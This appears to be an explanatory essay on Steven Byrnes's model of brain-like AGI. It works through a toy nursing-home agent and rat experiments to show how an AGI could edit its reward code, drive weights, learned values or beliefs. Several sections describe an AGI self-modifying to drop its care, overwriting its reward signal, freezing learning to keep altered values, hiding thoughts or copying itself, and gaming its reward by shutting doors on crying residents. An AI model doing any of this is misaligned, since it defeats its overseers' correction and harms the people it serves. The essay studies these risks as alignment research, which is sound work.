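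Byrnes calls redirecting an agent through the weighing job "real-time steering". When programmers change the reward function of an ordinary Atari-playing system, its behavior changes very gradually, but Byrnes argues that changing the weights in a brain-like AGI could immediately change its behavior, long-term plans and deepest desires. Something similar happens to people. Bad nausea can make even the abstract idea of cake slightly unpleasant, and an exhausted person may find their life's ambitions unappealing for an evening.

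He compares this to the steering wheel of a car, which has to turn the wheels immediately for the car to be safe. He thinks a human supervisor should likewise be able to change an AGI's motivations by pressing a button, even while the AGI is making opaque plans about the distant future. He admits he doesn't have a specific plan for using the button. Seeing what an AGI is trying to do would be much harder than seeing where a car is going.

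Real-time steering needs a separate learned predictor for each drive. In the small agent, w predicts only the sympathy reward, so the code can multiply it by k without changing anything else. Another agent with the same history might keep just one number, W, for how good helping has been overall. On average, helping has brought 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6, so W is about 6, and the agent helps whenever W is above 0.

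If this agent sets its weight on sympathy to zero, nothing happens at first. W contains no record of how much of the 6 came from sympathy, so the code can't take that part out. The edit can only change the rewards still to come. Each act of helping now brings −2, and after n acts

W = −2 + 8 × 0.9ⁿ

W falls from 0.03 after 13 acts to −0.17 after 14. The edit to k has become as slow as the edit to r and just as slow to undo.

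Byrnes points out that any reinforcement learner with a value function, not just a brain, could have real-time steering if its programmers split the reward into parts and trained a predictor for each. The split would also let an engineer see which drive makes a plan attractive, even if the plan is too complicated to follow. Both uses depend on the predictors being right. If the prediction w is high for something that only looks like relief, turning up k makes the AGI pursue the imitation harder.

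If a supervisor's button strengthens sympathy instantly by raising a number, k, an AGI could get rid of its sympathy by setting k to zero. An AGI with write access to its own code could do this in one step, and it might then have little reason to change k back.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

An experiment on rats suggests that animals have something like k. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) put twelve rats in a chamber where a metal lever sometimes came out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted salt water into the rat's mouth. The water was about three times as salty as the sea. The rats found it disgusting and could do nothing to prevent it. They quickly learned to turn away from the lever, and sometimes stayed pressed against the opposite wall. A second lever, with a different sound, was followed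 by sugar water, which they liked, and a third lever was followed by nothing.

After at least fifty pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe salt deficiency. The next day they presented the levers without any squirts. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went up to it and sniffed and nibbled it within seconds. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They hadn't tasted the salt water since the injections, so they couldn't have learned that they would now like it. (They did like it when the researchers gave it to them later that day.) Their behavior towards the other two levers didn't change, so the drugs hadn't just made them more active.

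The rats then had free access to salt for five days. In another test without squirts, they were much less attracted to the lever, although they had not tasted the very salty water since the earlier test day.

*Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) explains why a single stored value can't produce this result. A rat that had learned only "this lever is bad" would have kept avoiding the lever until it tasted the salt again and found it pleasant. To change its behavior at once, the rat must have learned that the lever predicts saltiness in particular, and its brain must have combined that prediction with its body's current state.

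Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge, Tindell and colleagues, 2009). If later events are left out, the pull of a cue is its learned value plus the natural logarithm of κ (kappa), a number for the current state of the body and brain. When that state is the same as during training, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the pull equals the learned value. If the learned value is −2 and κ rises to 100, the pull becomes −2 + 4.6 = 2.6. The small agent multiplies w by k instead, so a positive k can't make a negative value positive. To behave like the rats, it would need a k that can change sign.

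The result counts against a popular view in addiction research, that a cue's attraction comes entirely from the rewards that have followed it. Robinson and Berridge quote the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz, who wrote that repeated trials without reward progressively lower the predicted reward. His description fits the r edit, in which w declines a step at a time. But the rats wanted the lever even though all their past experience with it was bad.

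In Byrnes's *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), the rats' thought assessors predict that salt is coming both before and after the injections. The steering subsystem responds to that prediction differently after the injections because it has an innate rule that salt is good when the body lacks it. A shortage of salt can kill, so Byrnes isn't surprised that evolution built this rule into the genome instead of leaving animals to learn it by trial and error. He now says that his 2020 post on the experiment, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, contains many mistakes.

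He is not certain of the newer account either. The rats may occasionally have been slightly short of salt while growing up, and their food must have contained a little. They could have learned from this that salty things are good when they feel a certain way, in which case the value function would explain their behavior without an innate rule. Zhang and colleagues think laboratory animals almost never experience sodium deficiency, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

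The brain circuit responsible is also unclear. In a separate group of 21 rats, Robinson and Berridge found the strongest signs of activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, when the lever appeared during the deficiency. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that blocking dopamine receptors in that region did not change rats' appetite for salt.

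### Why a salt deficiency is not an edit

Even if Byrnes is right about the rats, nobody edited their innate rules. Salt deficiency, like hunger, is a variable that the rules take as input, and the drugs changed only that variable. Berridge's 2018 review, *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, lists everyday effects of the same kind, such as warmth feeling better to someone who is cold. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) reproduces sodium appetite in a simulated reinforcement learner by giving it a function that tracks how far the body is from its proper balance.

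The small agent could have a similar rule that sets k to 1 normally and to 0 when the battery is nearly empty. When the battery is low, the agent walks past a crying resident, and after an hour on the charger it helps again. If the AGI rewrote the rule so that k was always 0, charging would make no difference.

A salt-starved rat can probably also feel that something has changed. Both the learned and innate parts of its brain get this information, which is one reason it is hard to tell which of them produced the new behavior. An AGI that changed k wouldn't need to feel anything. The experiment therefore supports the claim that learned predictions can change in value immediately, without relearning. The further claim that rewriting k would work as quickly depends on the agent's design. Its formula gives the same result for k = 0 whether a flat battery or an edit set k to zero.

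### How far a change of weight reaches

In other experiments, rats failed to adjust to a new bodily state. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then tested the rats when they were thirsty, and neither the lever nor the chain delivered anything during the test. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, even though the lever had earned them a drink in training. Only rats that had drunk sugar water while thirsty before the training preferred the lever.

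Byrnes suspects that this has to do with timing. In the salt experiment, the squirt came just as the lever withdrew, but Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to press the lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap before they could drink. An earlier study by Balleine also supports this idea. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food when hungry kept pressing it when they were full, but then often didn't open the flap. Byrnes proposes that predictors of particular things, such as salt or food, respond strongly to what is about to happen and weakly to anything several steps away. The overall value estimate also responds to outcomes much further ahead.

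Dickinson noticed this in himself on a holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine, and threw up that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon. He felt sick only when he got close to the stalls, and he gagged when he put a piece in his mouth. On Byrnes's account, the overall value estimate led him to look for watermelon, and the nausea predictor responded only when the fruit was near. In January 2026, Byrnes added that he had oversimplified, since at least some of these specific predictions seem to extend further in humans. For example, after the gagging, just thinking about watermelon could probably have made Dickinson feel sick.

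If a brain-like AGI had the same limitation, setting k to zero would stop it from going to a crying resident but might not stop it from filling in a grant application for better pain relief. The application would still appeal to it because of the overall value estimate, which changes only through further experience. This weakens the claim that real-time steering can immediately redirect an agent's long-term plans. Programmers might solve the problem by building drive-specific predictors that respond to distant consequences as strongly as the overall estimate does. The small agent avoids the problem only because it never plans more than one step ahead.

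Habits could also preserve behavior when a weight changes. After enough repetitions, rats go on pressing a lever for food they no longer want. Byrnes attributes this to value having moved from the food to the pressing, so that the rat presses without thinking of the food. Dayan and Berridge suggest that the rat may have come to expect tasty food in general, which it still wants, rather than one particular food. An AGI that had answered ten thousand cries might answer the next one out of habit, even with k at zero and no thought of anyone's relief.

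A changed weight can even boost the wrong action. In a 1983 experiment, Dickinson and a colleague put rats in a cage with salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the salt-water door, and the plain-water door opened by itself. For the rest, the lever opened the plain-water door, and the salt-water door opened by itself. The researchers then made all the rats salt-deprived and disconnected the lever and doors. Both groups pressed the lever equally often, although pressing it had never brought salt to half of them, and they pressed it more when salt-deprived.

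Byrnes explains that just being in the cage made the rats expect salt. Their steering subsystem therefore responded positively to whatever they were thinking of doing, which was sometimes pressing the lever. An AGI that turned up its weight on sympathy while standing beside somebody in pain might similarly become keener on whatever plan it was considering, whether or not the plan would help.

### Overwriting the reward signal

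An AGI could also leave every rule in place and tamper with the code's output. The code stores each reward it computes in memory, and an agent with access to that memory could replace the number with a bigger one. This is wireheading in software, and it differs from the r edit and the k edit because the stored number combines the rewards from every drive.

Suppose the AGI fixes the signal at 10, whatever happens. Relief still brings 10, so w stays at 10. It would stay there even if someone had changed the rule to issue 0, because credit assignment receives only the overwritten signal.

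But everything else the agent does also brings 10. The small agent also has a learned value for walking on, which has been 0 until now. Sometimes it has to pass a crying resident because it is carrying somebody else, and each time the fixed signal raises the value of walking on, first to 1 and then to 1.9. After nine such occasions, walking on is worth about 6.1 and helping is still worth 6, so the agent starts ignoring cries even when its hands are free. Its rules about people have not changed. If it stopped overwriting the signal, the code's own rewards would return at once, but the agent would have to unlearn the value of walking on through experience.

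In Byrnes's model, a signal stuck at a high value would do more damage than setting r or k to zero. If every thought gets a high score, the agent has no reason to drop a bad plan and look for a better one, so Byrnes expects planning to become impossible. An AGI that set r or k to zero could still plan, because its other drives would still give good plans higher scores than bad ones.

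## Editing the learned value function

An AGI could also change what it has learned to value without changing its reward code. In the small agent, this means overwriting w, the learned value of another person's relief. Suppose the original agent, with r at 10 and k at 1, changes w from 10 to 0. When it next hears a cry, helping is worth 1 × 0.8 × 0 − 2 = −2, so the agent walks on.

This edit works as quickly as setting k to zero, but it can wear off without anyone reversing or even noticing it. The code still issues 10 whenever the agent perceives that somebody's pain has eased. If the agent sees a nurse comfort the resident, it receives 10 where w predicted 0, and credit assignment raises w to 1. After three such events w is 2.71, just as in an agent that is learning to care for the first time. Helping is then worth about 0.17, so the agent goes to the next person who cries out. Its own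 successes now raise w too, and after a total of 22 experiences of relief, w is above 9.

An agent that works alone at night doesn't recover. It walks past everyone who cries out, so it never perceives any relief and w stays at 0. With w at 0, it won't help even when helping takes very little effort. The agent that had set r to zero still had some care left after it stopped helping, enough that it would walk to the next bed.

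The size of the edit matters as well, because the agent helps whenever w is above 2.5.

| w just after the edit | Value of helping | Experiences of relief before the agent helps again |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | none, because it never stops |
| 2 | −0.4 | 1 |
| 0 | −2 | 3 |
| −10 | −10 | 10 |

If w is cut to 3, the agent keeps helping, and w is back above 9 after 19 experiences of relief. The agent also keeps helping if r is cut to 3, but w then settles at 3 and stays there.

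### When the edit lasts

An edit to a learned value lasts only while learning is off, while the agent doesn't have the experiences that would correct it, or while the new value is consistent with the reward code.

An AGI that could write to w could probably also set the learning rate for w to zero, and then w would stay at 0 no matter how many nurses the AGI watched comforting residents. Otherwise, w would stay at 0 only if the AGI missed the experiences that would correct it. That is harder in a busy nursing home, where it might see three residents comforted before lunch. The edited agent is indifferent to relief, so it has no particular reason to avoid seeing it unless it has some other motive, such as a wish to keep its new values.

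If the AGI also sets r to 0, the reward code matches the edit to w. The agent then stops helping at once, and watching nurses changes nothing, because w predicts 0 and the code issues 0. If an engineer found only the edit to w and set w back to 10, the care would fade again because r would still be 0. Restoring only r would bring the care back, but not until the agent saw some relief.

Some learned reactions may last even though learning is on and the agent keeps having the relevant experience. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes discusses people who panic at the thought of a spider. An assessor predicts strong arousal, and the steering subsystem usually acts on the prediction and produces the arousal, which seems to confirm it. Nothing in the brain supplies the information that garden spiders are harmless. The fear may persist through thousands of encounters,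 and correcting it may take carefully designed exposure therapy. The writer Scott Alexander calls such cases trapped priors. If an AGI's edit made it dread the residents, the dread might sustain itself in the same way, even in a crowded ward.

### Writing the number and steering credit assignment

The direct way to change a value is to write to the parameters that store it. People can't do this, since brain surgery is much harder than changing software. But they have some influence over what they come to like, and an AGI without access to its own parameters might too.

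Credit assignment attaches value to whatever thought is active when a reward arrives. An agent that could choose its thoughts at that moment could partly choose what it learns to want. For example, someone who hates running might concentrate on the rhythm of their steps just as a friend compliments them, and running might gain some value from the compliment.

It's harder to unlearn a value this way. Thinking about clean floors whenever a resident's pain eases wouldn't weaken the small agent's care, because w already predicts the reward correctly and so there is no error whose credit could be redirected. The agent would have to think about relief while something disappointing or painful happened. If it could attribute a punishment of −10 to w each time, five such exercises would be enough, as they were when the code itself punished relief.

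However, the punishment might not count against w. Byrnes points out that credit assignment seems to favor some pairings over others. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before a shock and to feel sick at a taste that comes before nausea, but they don't easily link tastes with shocks or sounds with nausea. He suggests that the predictor for nausea may receive information about tastes but not about sounds. An AGI with a separate predictor for each drive could have a similar problem. Pain would mainly train the predictor for pain, so the AGI might end up both wanting and dreading other people's relief.

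Timing is another obstacle. Suppose you are walking down the street, thinking about a television program, when somebody punches you in the back. The pain takes over your thoughts almost immediately. Byrnes thinks the brain mostly makes that switch before it assigns credit, since otherwise you would expect a sore back whenever you thought about the program. A person who wants to attach the pain to the program has to keep thinking about the program while being punched.

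Byrnes also gives a general reason to expect that people can't control credit assignment at will. If the thought generator could adjust the assessors, it could get high scores for thoughts that didn't help survival, so evolution would have favored brains in which it couldn't. He gives the example of crying when his boss yelled at him, even though he badly wanted not to.

Still, he can bring on tears, at least a little, by imagining kittens shivering in the rain. He thinks that someone who hates a thing could get themselves to love it by thinking the right thoughts at the right time, though this would take planning and skill at observing their own mind. He bases this on introspection and the design of his model, not on an experiment. He adds that an AGI might have an easier time than a person, because it may be able to break into its own assessors and change the settings.

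### What the edit leaves behind

The small agent stores its care for others in one number, but a larger value function would spread it over many concepts. In Byrnes's simplified picture, a thought's value is something like a weighted average of the values of its pieces. The thought "I'll take the first-aid course so that I can relieve people's pain" includes relief, the course, the trainer, and perhaps a pleasant classroom. Setting the value of relief to zero removes only relief's contribution. Suffering is a separate concept, so the AGI might still find it bad and work to prevent it.

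The liking for first-aid courses would probably remain as well, even if the AGI first took them only because they led to relief. Byrnes describes a similar experience with his smartphone. At first he took it out of his pocket to check Twitter, and only the Twitter part of the plan appealed to him. After enough repetitions, credit assignment attached value to taking out the phone itself, and he began doing it without knowing why.

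Philosophers often distinguish instrumental preferences, for things that are useful, from final preferences, for things wanted for their own sake. Byrnes doubts that the brain's algorithms make this distinction at any deep level. A plan that scores high because it is useful goes through the same computation as one that scores high for its own sake. He mentions a survey asking whether people cared about beautiful things existing deep underground, where nobody would ever see them. He expects some people to answer that they've never thought about it and need a moment to decide, which would be odd if the brain already stored its final preferences.

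In the bakery example, a leftover value leads the agent back to the experience that undoes an edit. After many visits, eating the cake has a value of 10 and ordering it has a value of 9. Suppose somebody sets V(eating) to 0 and changes nothing else. The agent still wants to order, because V(ordering) is still 9. On the next visit, ordering leads to something with no value, so credit assignment lowers V(ordering) to 4.5. But the agent then eats the cake, which tastes as good as ever, and V(eating) rises to 5. On the following visit, V(ordering) stays at 4.5 while V(eating) rises to 7.5, and from then on both increase.

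An AGI that had deleted the value of relief might go to its first-aid course in the same way. If the course included a hospital visit, the AGI would see people's pain ease and, through the reward code, begin learning to care again. To prevent this, it would have to find everything it had learned to value because of relief. Byrnes has wondered whether designers could build an AGI that recorded where each value came from, linking the phone to Twitter and Twitter to some innate drive. Such a record would make the search much easier, but he was brainstorming and doesn't know whether it would work.

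### Rats that pressed for food they had rejected

Psychologists have tested whether an action keeps its value when its outcome loses value. In 1981 Dickinson and C. D. Adams published experiments in which hungry rats earned one kind of food pellet by pressing a lever and received another kind for free. The researchers then paired one of the two kinds with injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until the rats stopped eating that kind. They then gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it delivered nothing, so the rats couldn't learn during the test that pressing led to food they now disliked.

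Rats that had developed an aversion to the pellets they earned by pressing a lever pressed it less than rats that had become averse to the free pellets. The rats must have learned which food the lever produced and combined this with the food's new value. In this case, changing the value of the goal also changed the appeal of the action.

In a study published the next year, Adams let some rats earn 100 pellets and others 500 before the nausea treatment. After the treatment, the 100-pellet group pressed the lever less. The 500-pellet group refused to eat the pellets but still pressed about as often as rats that had no aversion to them. Their pressing seemed to have become a habit that no longer depended on wanting the food, as Byrnes's account of value moving from the food to the lever would predict.

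The treatment differs slightly from the edit to w. Nausea probably also made the pellets taste bad, so eating one would have confirmed the rats' new dislike, whereas the small agent's code still rewards relief. The test is still relevant because it measured whether an action keeps its appeal before the rats experience its result again.

Later studies have made the effect of long training look less dependable. In 2010 Kosaki and Dickinson found that rats trained on two levers, each for a different food, still adjusted when a food lost its value, even after extended training. A 2009 study by Tricomi and colleagues seemed to show habits forming in people. Volunteers who practiced pressing buttons for snacks over three days kept pressing for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, while those who practiced for one day cut back. But in 2018 de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in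 which longer training did not produce habits in people. In 2022 Pool and colleagues published a preregistered study, planned jointly by four laboratories, that found no overall effect of the amount of training.

These results leave little doubt that habits exist, but they make it hard to predict when one will form. An AGI that had answered ten thousand cries wouldn't necessarily keep answering them after deleting the value of relief. If it knew several ways to help and used them for different purposes, it might adjust immediately, like the rats with two levers.

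### A plan to write in a good value

Designers could use the same kind of edit to give an AGI a value it lacked. In 2023 Byrnes described such a plan for what he calls "mediocre alignment", and said he didn't know whether it would lead to a good future.

He begins with a person who becomes devoted to the moon after hearing the coolest person they can imagine call it wonderful. They look at it more, collect pictures of it, and strongly oppose any villain who wants to blow it up. The brain can attach value to any concept, and this value then affects every plan that involves the concept. This happens even with the moon, which it makes little sense to call good or bad because it is neither an action nor an outcome.

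To make an AGI value human flourishing, the designers would first train it until it understood a good deal about people. Then they would show it videos and note which of its artificial neurons were active when somebody spoke about human flourishing. After checking that these neurons represented the concept, they would set the concept's value extremely high in the learned value function, and perhaps set the value of everything else to zero.

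The designers could choose the wrong neurons. For example, the neurons might represent a person saying "human flourishing" in a video, and the AGI would then want more such videos. Byrnes concedes this and would rely on interpretability research to examine when the neurons are active and what they connect to. He chose human flourishing over something like "I am being sincerely helpful" partly because, to find the neurons for sincere helpfulness, the designers would have to catch the AGI being sincerely helpful, and they couldn't tell this from pretense.

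An AGI that valued only human flourishing might also neglect to charge its batteries. In principle it could reason every time that charging would eventually help people flourish, but Byrnes thinks this is unrealistic for an agent with limited foresight. He would therefore let the old values fade gradually while credit assignment gave useful steps new values. Charging would then have a value of its own, which brings back the problem of leftover values. The AGI might reflect on its life and decide that it cares more about charging than about people. Byrnes replies that a useful step normally gets less value than the thing it leads to. In the cake example, ordering the cake stayed at a value of 9 while eating it was at 10. He therefore hopes that human flourishing would keep the highest value, but admits that it might not.

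The designers would also have to time the edit carefully. They cannot raise the value the AGI assigns to human flourishing until it understands the concept, but they must do so before it is able or willing to hide its thoughts and make copies of itself. Byrnes hopes there would be a gap between these two stages and that limiting the AGI's contact with the world would help, but he acknowledges that the plan could fail here.

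The AI safety researcher John Wentworth had proposed a similar plan, "Just Retarget the Search", in 2022. He expects beliefs and desires to emerge together in one large learned structure, while Byrnes expects the source code to keep them separate. The edit would be easier if Byrnes is right, because the designers would at least know where the values were.

### Over-sculpting and under-sculpting

If credit assignment continues as usual after the edit, it will move the new value towards whatever the reward code supports, as it did with w. Byrnes would therefore either switch off updates to the AGI's desires or change the algorithm so that nothing could weaken or rival the value placed on human flourishing. The world model would continue to update, since the AGI has to keep learning how the world works. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he explains why he has become more pessimistic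 about this approach.

Byrnes uses "sculpting" for the way reward gradually shapes desires. Over-sculpting means letting this continue until the desires fit the reward code too well, including its mistakes. Suppose the nursing home's programmers wanted to reward relief, but their code gives a reward of 10 whenever the crying stops. For months the AGI comforts people and learns to value their relief. One day it closes a door, no longer hears the crying, and receives 10. Credit assignment then attaches value to closing doors. As the AGI discovers more cases where the code rewards something other than relief, it exploits them more, which is called specification gaming. Byrnes's example is an AGI that gets good feedback from people by kidnapping their families.

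If the programmers had stopped updating the AGI's desires before it closed that door, it would have kept wanting relief. This resembles early stopping, a standard machine learning technique that ends training before a model starts fitting the quirks of its data. Early stopping works when the model learns the right pattern first. Byrnes doubts this will happen with the desires that matter most. For example, he thinks an AGI would learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because people react visibly when they catch it. Stopping early would then preserve the wrong desire.

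Another problem with stopping the updates is that the AGI's desires at that point may depend on the order of its experiences or even on the random numbers it started with. Byrnes calls this a minor problem, and says that an AGI that maximized its reward would at least be easier to reason about, since people could study the reward code.

He considers changes in the AGI's concepts the major problem with under-sculpting. A concept such as human flourishing is a loose set of associations, including health, freedom, pleasure and friendship, which usually go together. New technology or a better understanding of the world could lead to cases where they don't. People who meet such a case think it over and notice how they feel about it, drawing on their social instincts each time. An AGI with a frozen value and no such instincts would have nothing similar to draw on. It might settle on a preference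 almost at random, or replace the old concept with new ones it doesn't value.

Byrnes thinks people underestimate this danger because "human flourishing" is partly a synonym for "good". When you judge whether some strange future counts as flourishing, you check whether it seems good to you, so the concept appears to handle new cases well. An AGI would have only the bundle of associations to judge by.

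Large language models give sensible answers about strange futures, so they seem to be a counterexample. Byrnes replies that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so these futures are not really new to the models. A commenter objected that models such as Claude can reason carefully about fairly unfamiliar moral questions, and that people are not obviously good at truly new ones either; ancient Egyptians, for example, would probably think poorly of modern morality. Byrnes answered that today's models behave well mainly because they learn by imitating people, which he doesn't expect a brain-like AGI to do. But he also said he might have been thinking about the "human flourishing" argument in the wrong way.

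### Selective updating

An AGI could also update some desires and protect others, and Byrnes thinks human compassion works partly like this. He imagines an all-powerful being who offers him a small bubble tea for his spouse if he presses a button that destroys a distant planet of happy aliens. Nobody could ever find out, but he wouldn't press it, because the thought of their suffering is unpleasant in itself. He argues that the brain learns to recognize other people from those who are physically present, and that it pauses this learning when nobody is there, so people don't gradually learn that those out of sight don't count.

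Another commenter thought that at least a few percent of people would keep pressing such a button, and that much good behavior depends on the chance of getting caught. Byrnes agreed. He had offered the example only to show that this kind of compassion is possible.

He has since corrected the lesson he drew from it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he writes that pausing updates alone doesn't make anyone kind, and tends to produce phobias and aversion to risk. The refusal to press the button comes from a reward that responds to the right thing, the belief that the aliens are happy. An AGI can protect its care for people by freezing w, but if w is zero, freezing it preserves the AGI's indifference.

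In the same notes, he says that neither continuing the updates nor stopping them seems acceptable. Continuing leads towards specification gaming, and stopping leaves the AGI with values that gradually lose their meaning. He points out that human societies would face this dilemma even if AGI were impossible. If he had to choose, he would mostly continue the updates, as people do, and trust the AGI to look ahead and protect the values it cared about. Designers who made this choice couldn't rely on installing one good value, because the reward code would keep changing it.

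## Editing the world model

An AGI could stop helping because its beliefs had changed, even if it left its reward code and learned values alone. In the small agent, beliefs enter the calculation through p, the chance that helping will bring relief.

### Changing a prediction

Suppose the original agent, with r and w at 10 and k at 1, changes p from 0.8 to 0.1. Helping is now worth 1 × 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1, so when a resident cries out, the agent walks on. If there is also a bell that always brings a nurse who can ease the pain, and reaching it takes as much effort as helping, ringing it is worth 1 × 1 × 10 − 2 = 8, so the agent rings it. The agent still cares about the resident as much as before, because the edit changed only its belief about what works.

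Ordinary learning can have the same effect. If the home switched to a painkiller that rarely helped, an observant agent would lower p to 0.1 without tampering, and nobody would call that editing its social drives.

If 0.1 is wrong, experience can correct it, and reward plays no part in the correction. Suppose the world model moves p a tenth of the way towards 1 after each success and a tenth of the way towards 0 after each failure. Two successes in a row raise p from 0.1 to 0.19 and then to 0.271, and helping is then worth 0.71. But the agent has to try, and at p = 0.1 it tries only when the effort is very small. Straightening a pillow within reach might take an effort of 0.5, so it is worth 1 × 0.1 × 10 − 0.5 = 0.5. Watching nurses succeed restored w after an edit, but it may not change p, because the agent can always conclude that nurses are better at this than it is.

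### Changing who counts as a person

Now suppose the AGI leaves r, k and w unchanged and keeps p at 0.8 for the residents it knows, but stops classing strangers as persons. A visitor falls in the corridor and cries out. The AGI now regards the visitor as it would a doll, so p is zero, helping is worth −2, and it walks past. When a resident it knows cries out a minute later, helping is still worth 6.

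Whether this edit lasts depends on how the reward code detects relief, which the small agent's rule leaves open.

The reward code might respond to raw sound. Rats sometimes free a trapped companion, and in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* Byrnes suggests that this might only require happy rats to make a certain squeak that other rats find rewarding. Suppose the AGI's code issues a reward of 10 whenever a cry gives way to a calm voice. When a nurse comforts the fallen visitor, the code issues 10 regardless of what the AGI believes about visitors.

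Credit goes to whatever concept is active, which here is "a noisy object going quiet", because the AGI has just perceived that. After three such events, the concept has a value of 2.71. If the AGI thinks it has a 0.8 chance of quieting the next noisy object, going over to it is now worth 0.8 × 2.71 − 2 = 0.17, so the AGI goes.

The AGI therefore helps strangers again, but it does so to get quiet, which it could just as well get by shutting the door on them. Shutting the door produces no calm voice and no reward, so the value of quiet falls to 2.44 and the AGI goes back to ignoring strangers. Throughout, w stays at 10 because the idea of another person's relief was never active when the rewards came. Restoring the old boundary immediately makes helping a stranger worth 6 again, though some liking for quiet remains.

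Alternatively, the code might detect relief through thought assessors, which read learned concepts. An assessor that has learned to respond to people in pain will not respond when a noisy object goes quiet, so the code issues no reward for the visitor's relief and no value changes. Helping a stranger will still be worth −2 even after the AGI has watched a hundred nurses comfort strangers. The edit has changed which events bring reward, although the reward code is the same.

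Byrnes's circuit for human compassion combines the two arrangements. A face or a voice can switch on its "thinking of another person" flag directly, but the circuit also needs a predicted feeling, which depends on the world model. An observer who believed that strangers feel nothing could therefore look at a stranger's face, with the flag on, and feel no sympathy.

| How the observer regards the stranger | Flag | Predicted feeling | Effect of the stranger's pain on the observer |
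|---|---|---|---|
| A person and a friend | on | pain | unpleasant |
| A person and an enemy | on | pain | pleasant |
| A person who feels nothing | on | none | none |
| An object | off | none | none |

Keeping the flag off while the stranger is in plain view takes some effort. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes suggests that people do this by paying attention to something other than the face, such as a deformity.

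The boundary can also move outwards. An AGI that classed dolls as persons would value helping a doll at 6 and might neglect the residents to do so. Byrnes counts concern for teddy bears as a mistake of this kind. He also includes Google engineer Blake Lemoine's efforts on behalf of the chatbot LaMDA, but those were a mistake only if LaMDA had no welfare to protect.

### Cruelty and indifference

People seem to make similar edits to their models of one another. Two weeks after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the psychologists Amy Cuddy, Mindi Rock and Michael Norton asked volunteers what a victim was feeling. The volunteers attributed fewer complex emotions, such as anguish and remorse, to a victim from another racial or ethnic group than to one from their own. Those who did attribute such emotions to a victim from another group were more likely to say they would help with the relief effort.

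This is what we would expect from the boundary edit, but the volunteers only stated their intentions, and the study can't show which came first. Some volunteers may have already disliked the other group and thought less of its members' inner lives as a result, an effect that Giner-Sorolla and colleagues also describe.

Other writers doubt that dehumanization explains much cruelty. The philosopher Kate Manne argues in *Down Girl* (2017) that people often treat others brutally because they see them as human, since only a human can be a rival or a traitor. The psychologist Harriet Over similarly argued in 2021 that propagandists who call a group vermin usually also accuse it of plotting and betrayal, accusations that make sense only against humans.

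Experiments by Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham, published in 2017, suggest that each side is right about a different kind of violence. Describing strangers in dehumanizing terms made participants more willing to harm them for money, but not more eager to harm strangers who had behaved immorally. Someone who wants to punish a wrongdoer wants the wrongdoer to suffer and to understand why, which would be impossible if the wrongdoer were an object.

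Both results fit the table above. An observer who sees a person as an object feels no sympathy to restrain them from harming that person for money. An observer who sees the person as an enemy enjoys their pain, which requires the flag to be on and the world model to contain the pain. Byrnes designed the circuit to explain both compassion and spite, so this agreement is weak evidence for it. It suggests that an AGI that stopped classing strangers as persons would have no wish to hurt them, but would move one out of its way as it would any other object.

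The word "dehumanization" also covers beliefs that would have different effects in this model. Psychologists distinguish likening people to animals from likening them to machines. Someone who thinks of a stranger as an animal can still pity them, as people pity an injured dog, because animals feel pain. Of the two beliefs, only thinking of the stranger as a machine removes the stranger's pain from the world model.

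### The agent's model of itself

A world model also represents the agent itself, including what it is likely to do next. Many ways of helping take several steps, and the first step is pointless unless the agent expects to finish. Let q be the agent's own estimate of the chance that it will go through with helping once it reaches the bed. The plan is then worth

k·q·p·w − c

With q at 1, this gives 6, as before. If the agent edits its picture of itself so that q is 0.2, the plan is worth 1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 10 − 2 = −0.4, and the agent stays where it is. The value of p hasn't changed, because the agent still believes that helping works, but it expects to lose its nerve. Because it doesn't set out, it never discovers that it would have followed through.

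An AGI might instead edit its beliefs about its own values. This would have little effect at first. The formula contains w but not the agent's beliefs about w, so an AGI that believed it was heartless would still value helping at 6 and would still go to help. Likewise, an AGI whose w was 0 would walk past people in pain even if it believed it was compassionate.

Such beliefs could matter later, because an agent can also like or dislike its own values. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes treats "obeying the law" and "I value obeying the law" as separate concepts, each with its own valence. He expects that an AGI that likes obeying the law will usually come to like valuing it too, because wanting to obey the law leads to obeying it. That step depends on the AGI's self-model. If the AGI came to believe that its wishes had no influence on its actions, it would no longer see caring about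 the residents as a way to get them helped, and it would have less reason to protect its care.

### When the world model is rebuilt

An agent can lose a concept without anyone deciding to edit its world model. This can happen in an ontological crisis, when the agent has to rebuild part of that model on a new foundation and its old goals no longer clearly refer to anything. For example, a religious person who wants to get into heaven may stop believing heaven exists.

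Byrnes imagines an AGI with the goal "do what the human wants". At first, its crude understanding of psychology treats the human as a single rational agent, so the goal seems clear. Then it learns that the human has conflicting wants, that these change with the situation, and that they come from a brain made of neurons. It may keep the same goal, but the goal no longer refers to one obvious thing. Byrnes doesn't think it is obvious how the AGI would resolve this.

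He also points out that nobody could predict when such a crisis would come. An AGI might be helpful for seven years, then read a philosophy book and adopt panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind. As it fits its old values to this new view, it might stop valuing human lives above rocks. In terms of the small agent, this edit moves the boundary so far outwards that it includes everything.

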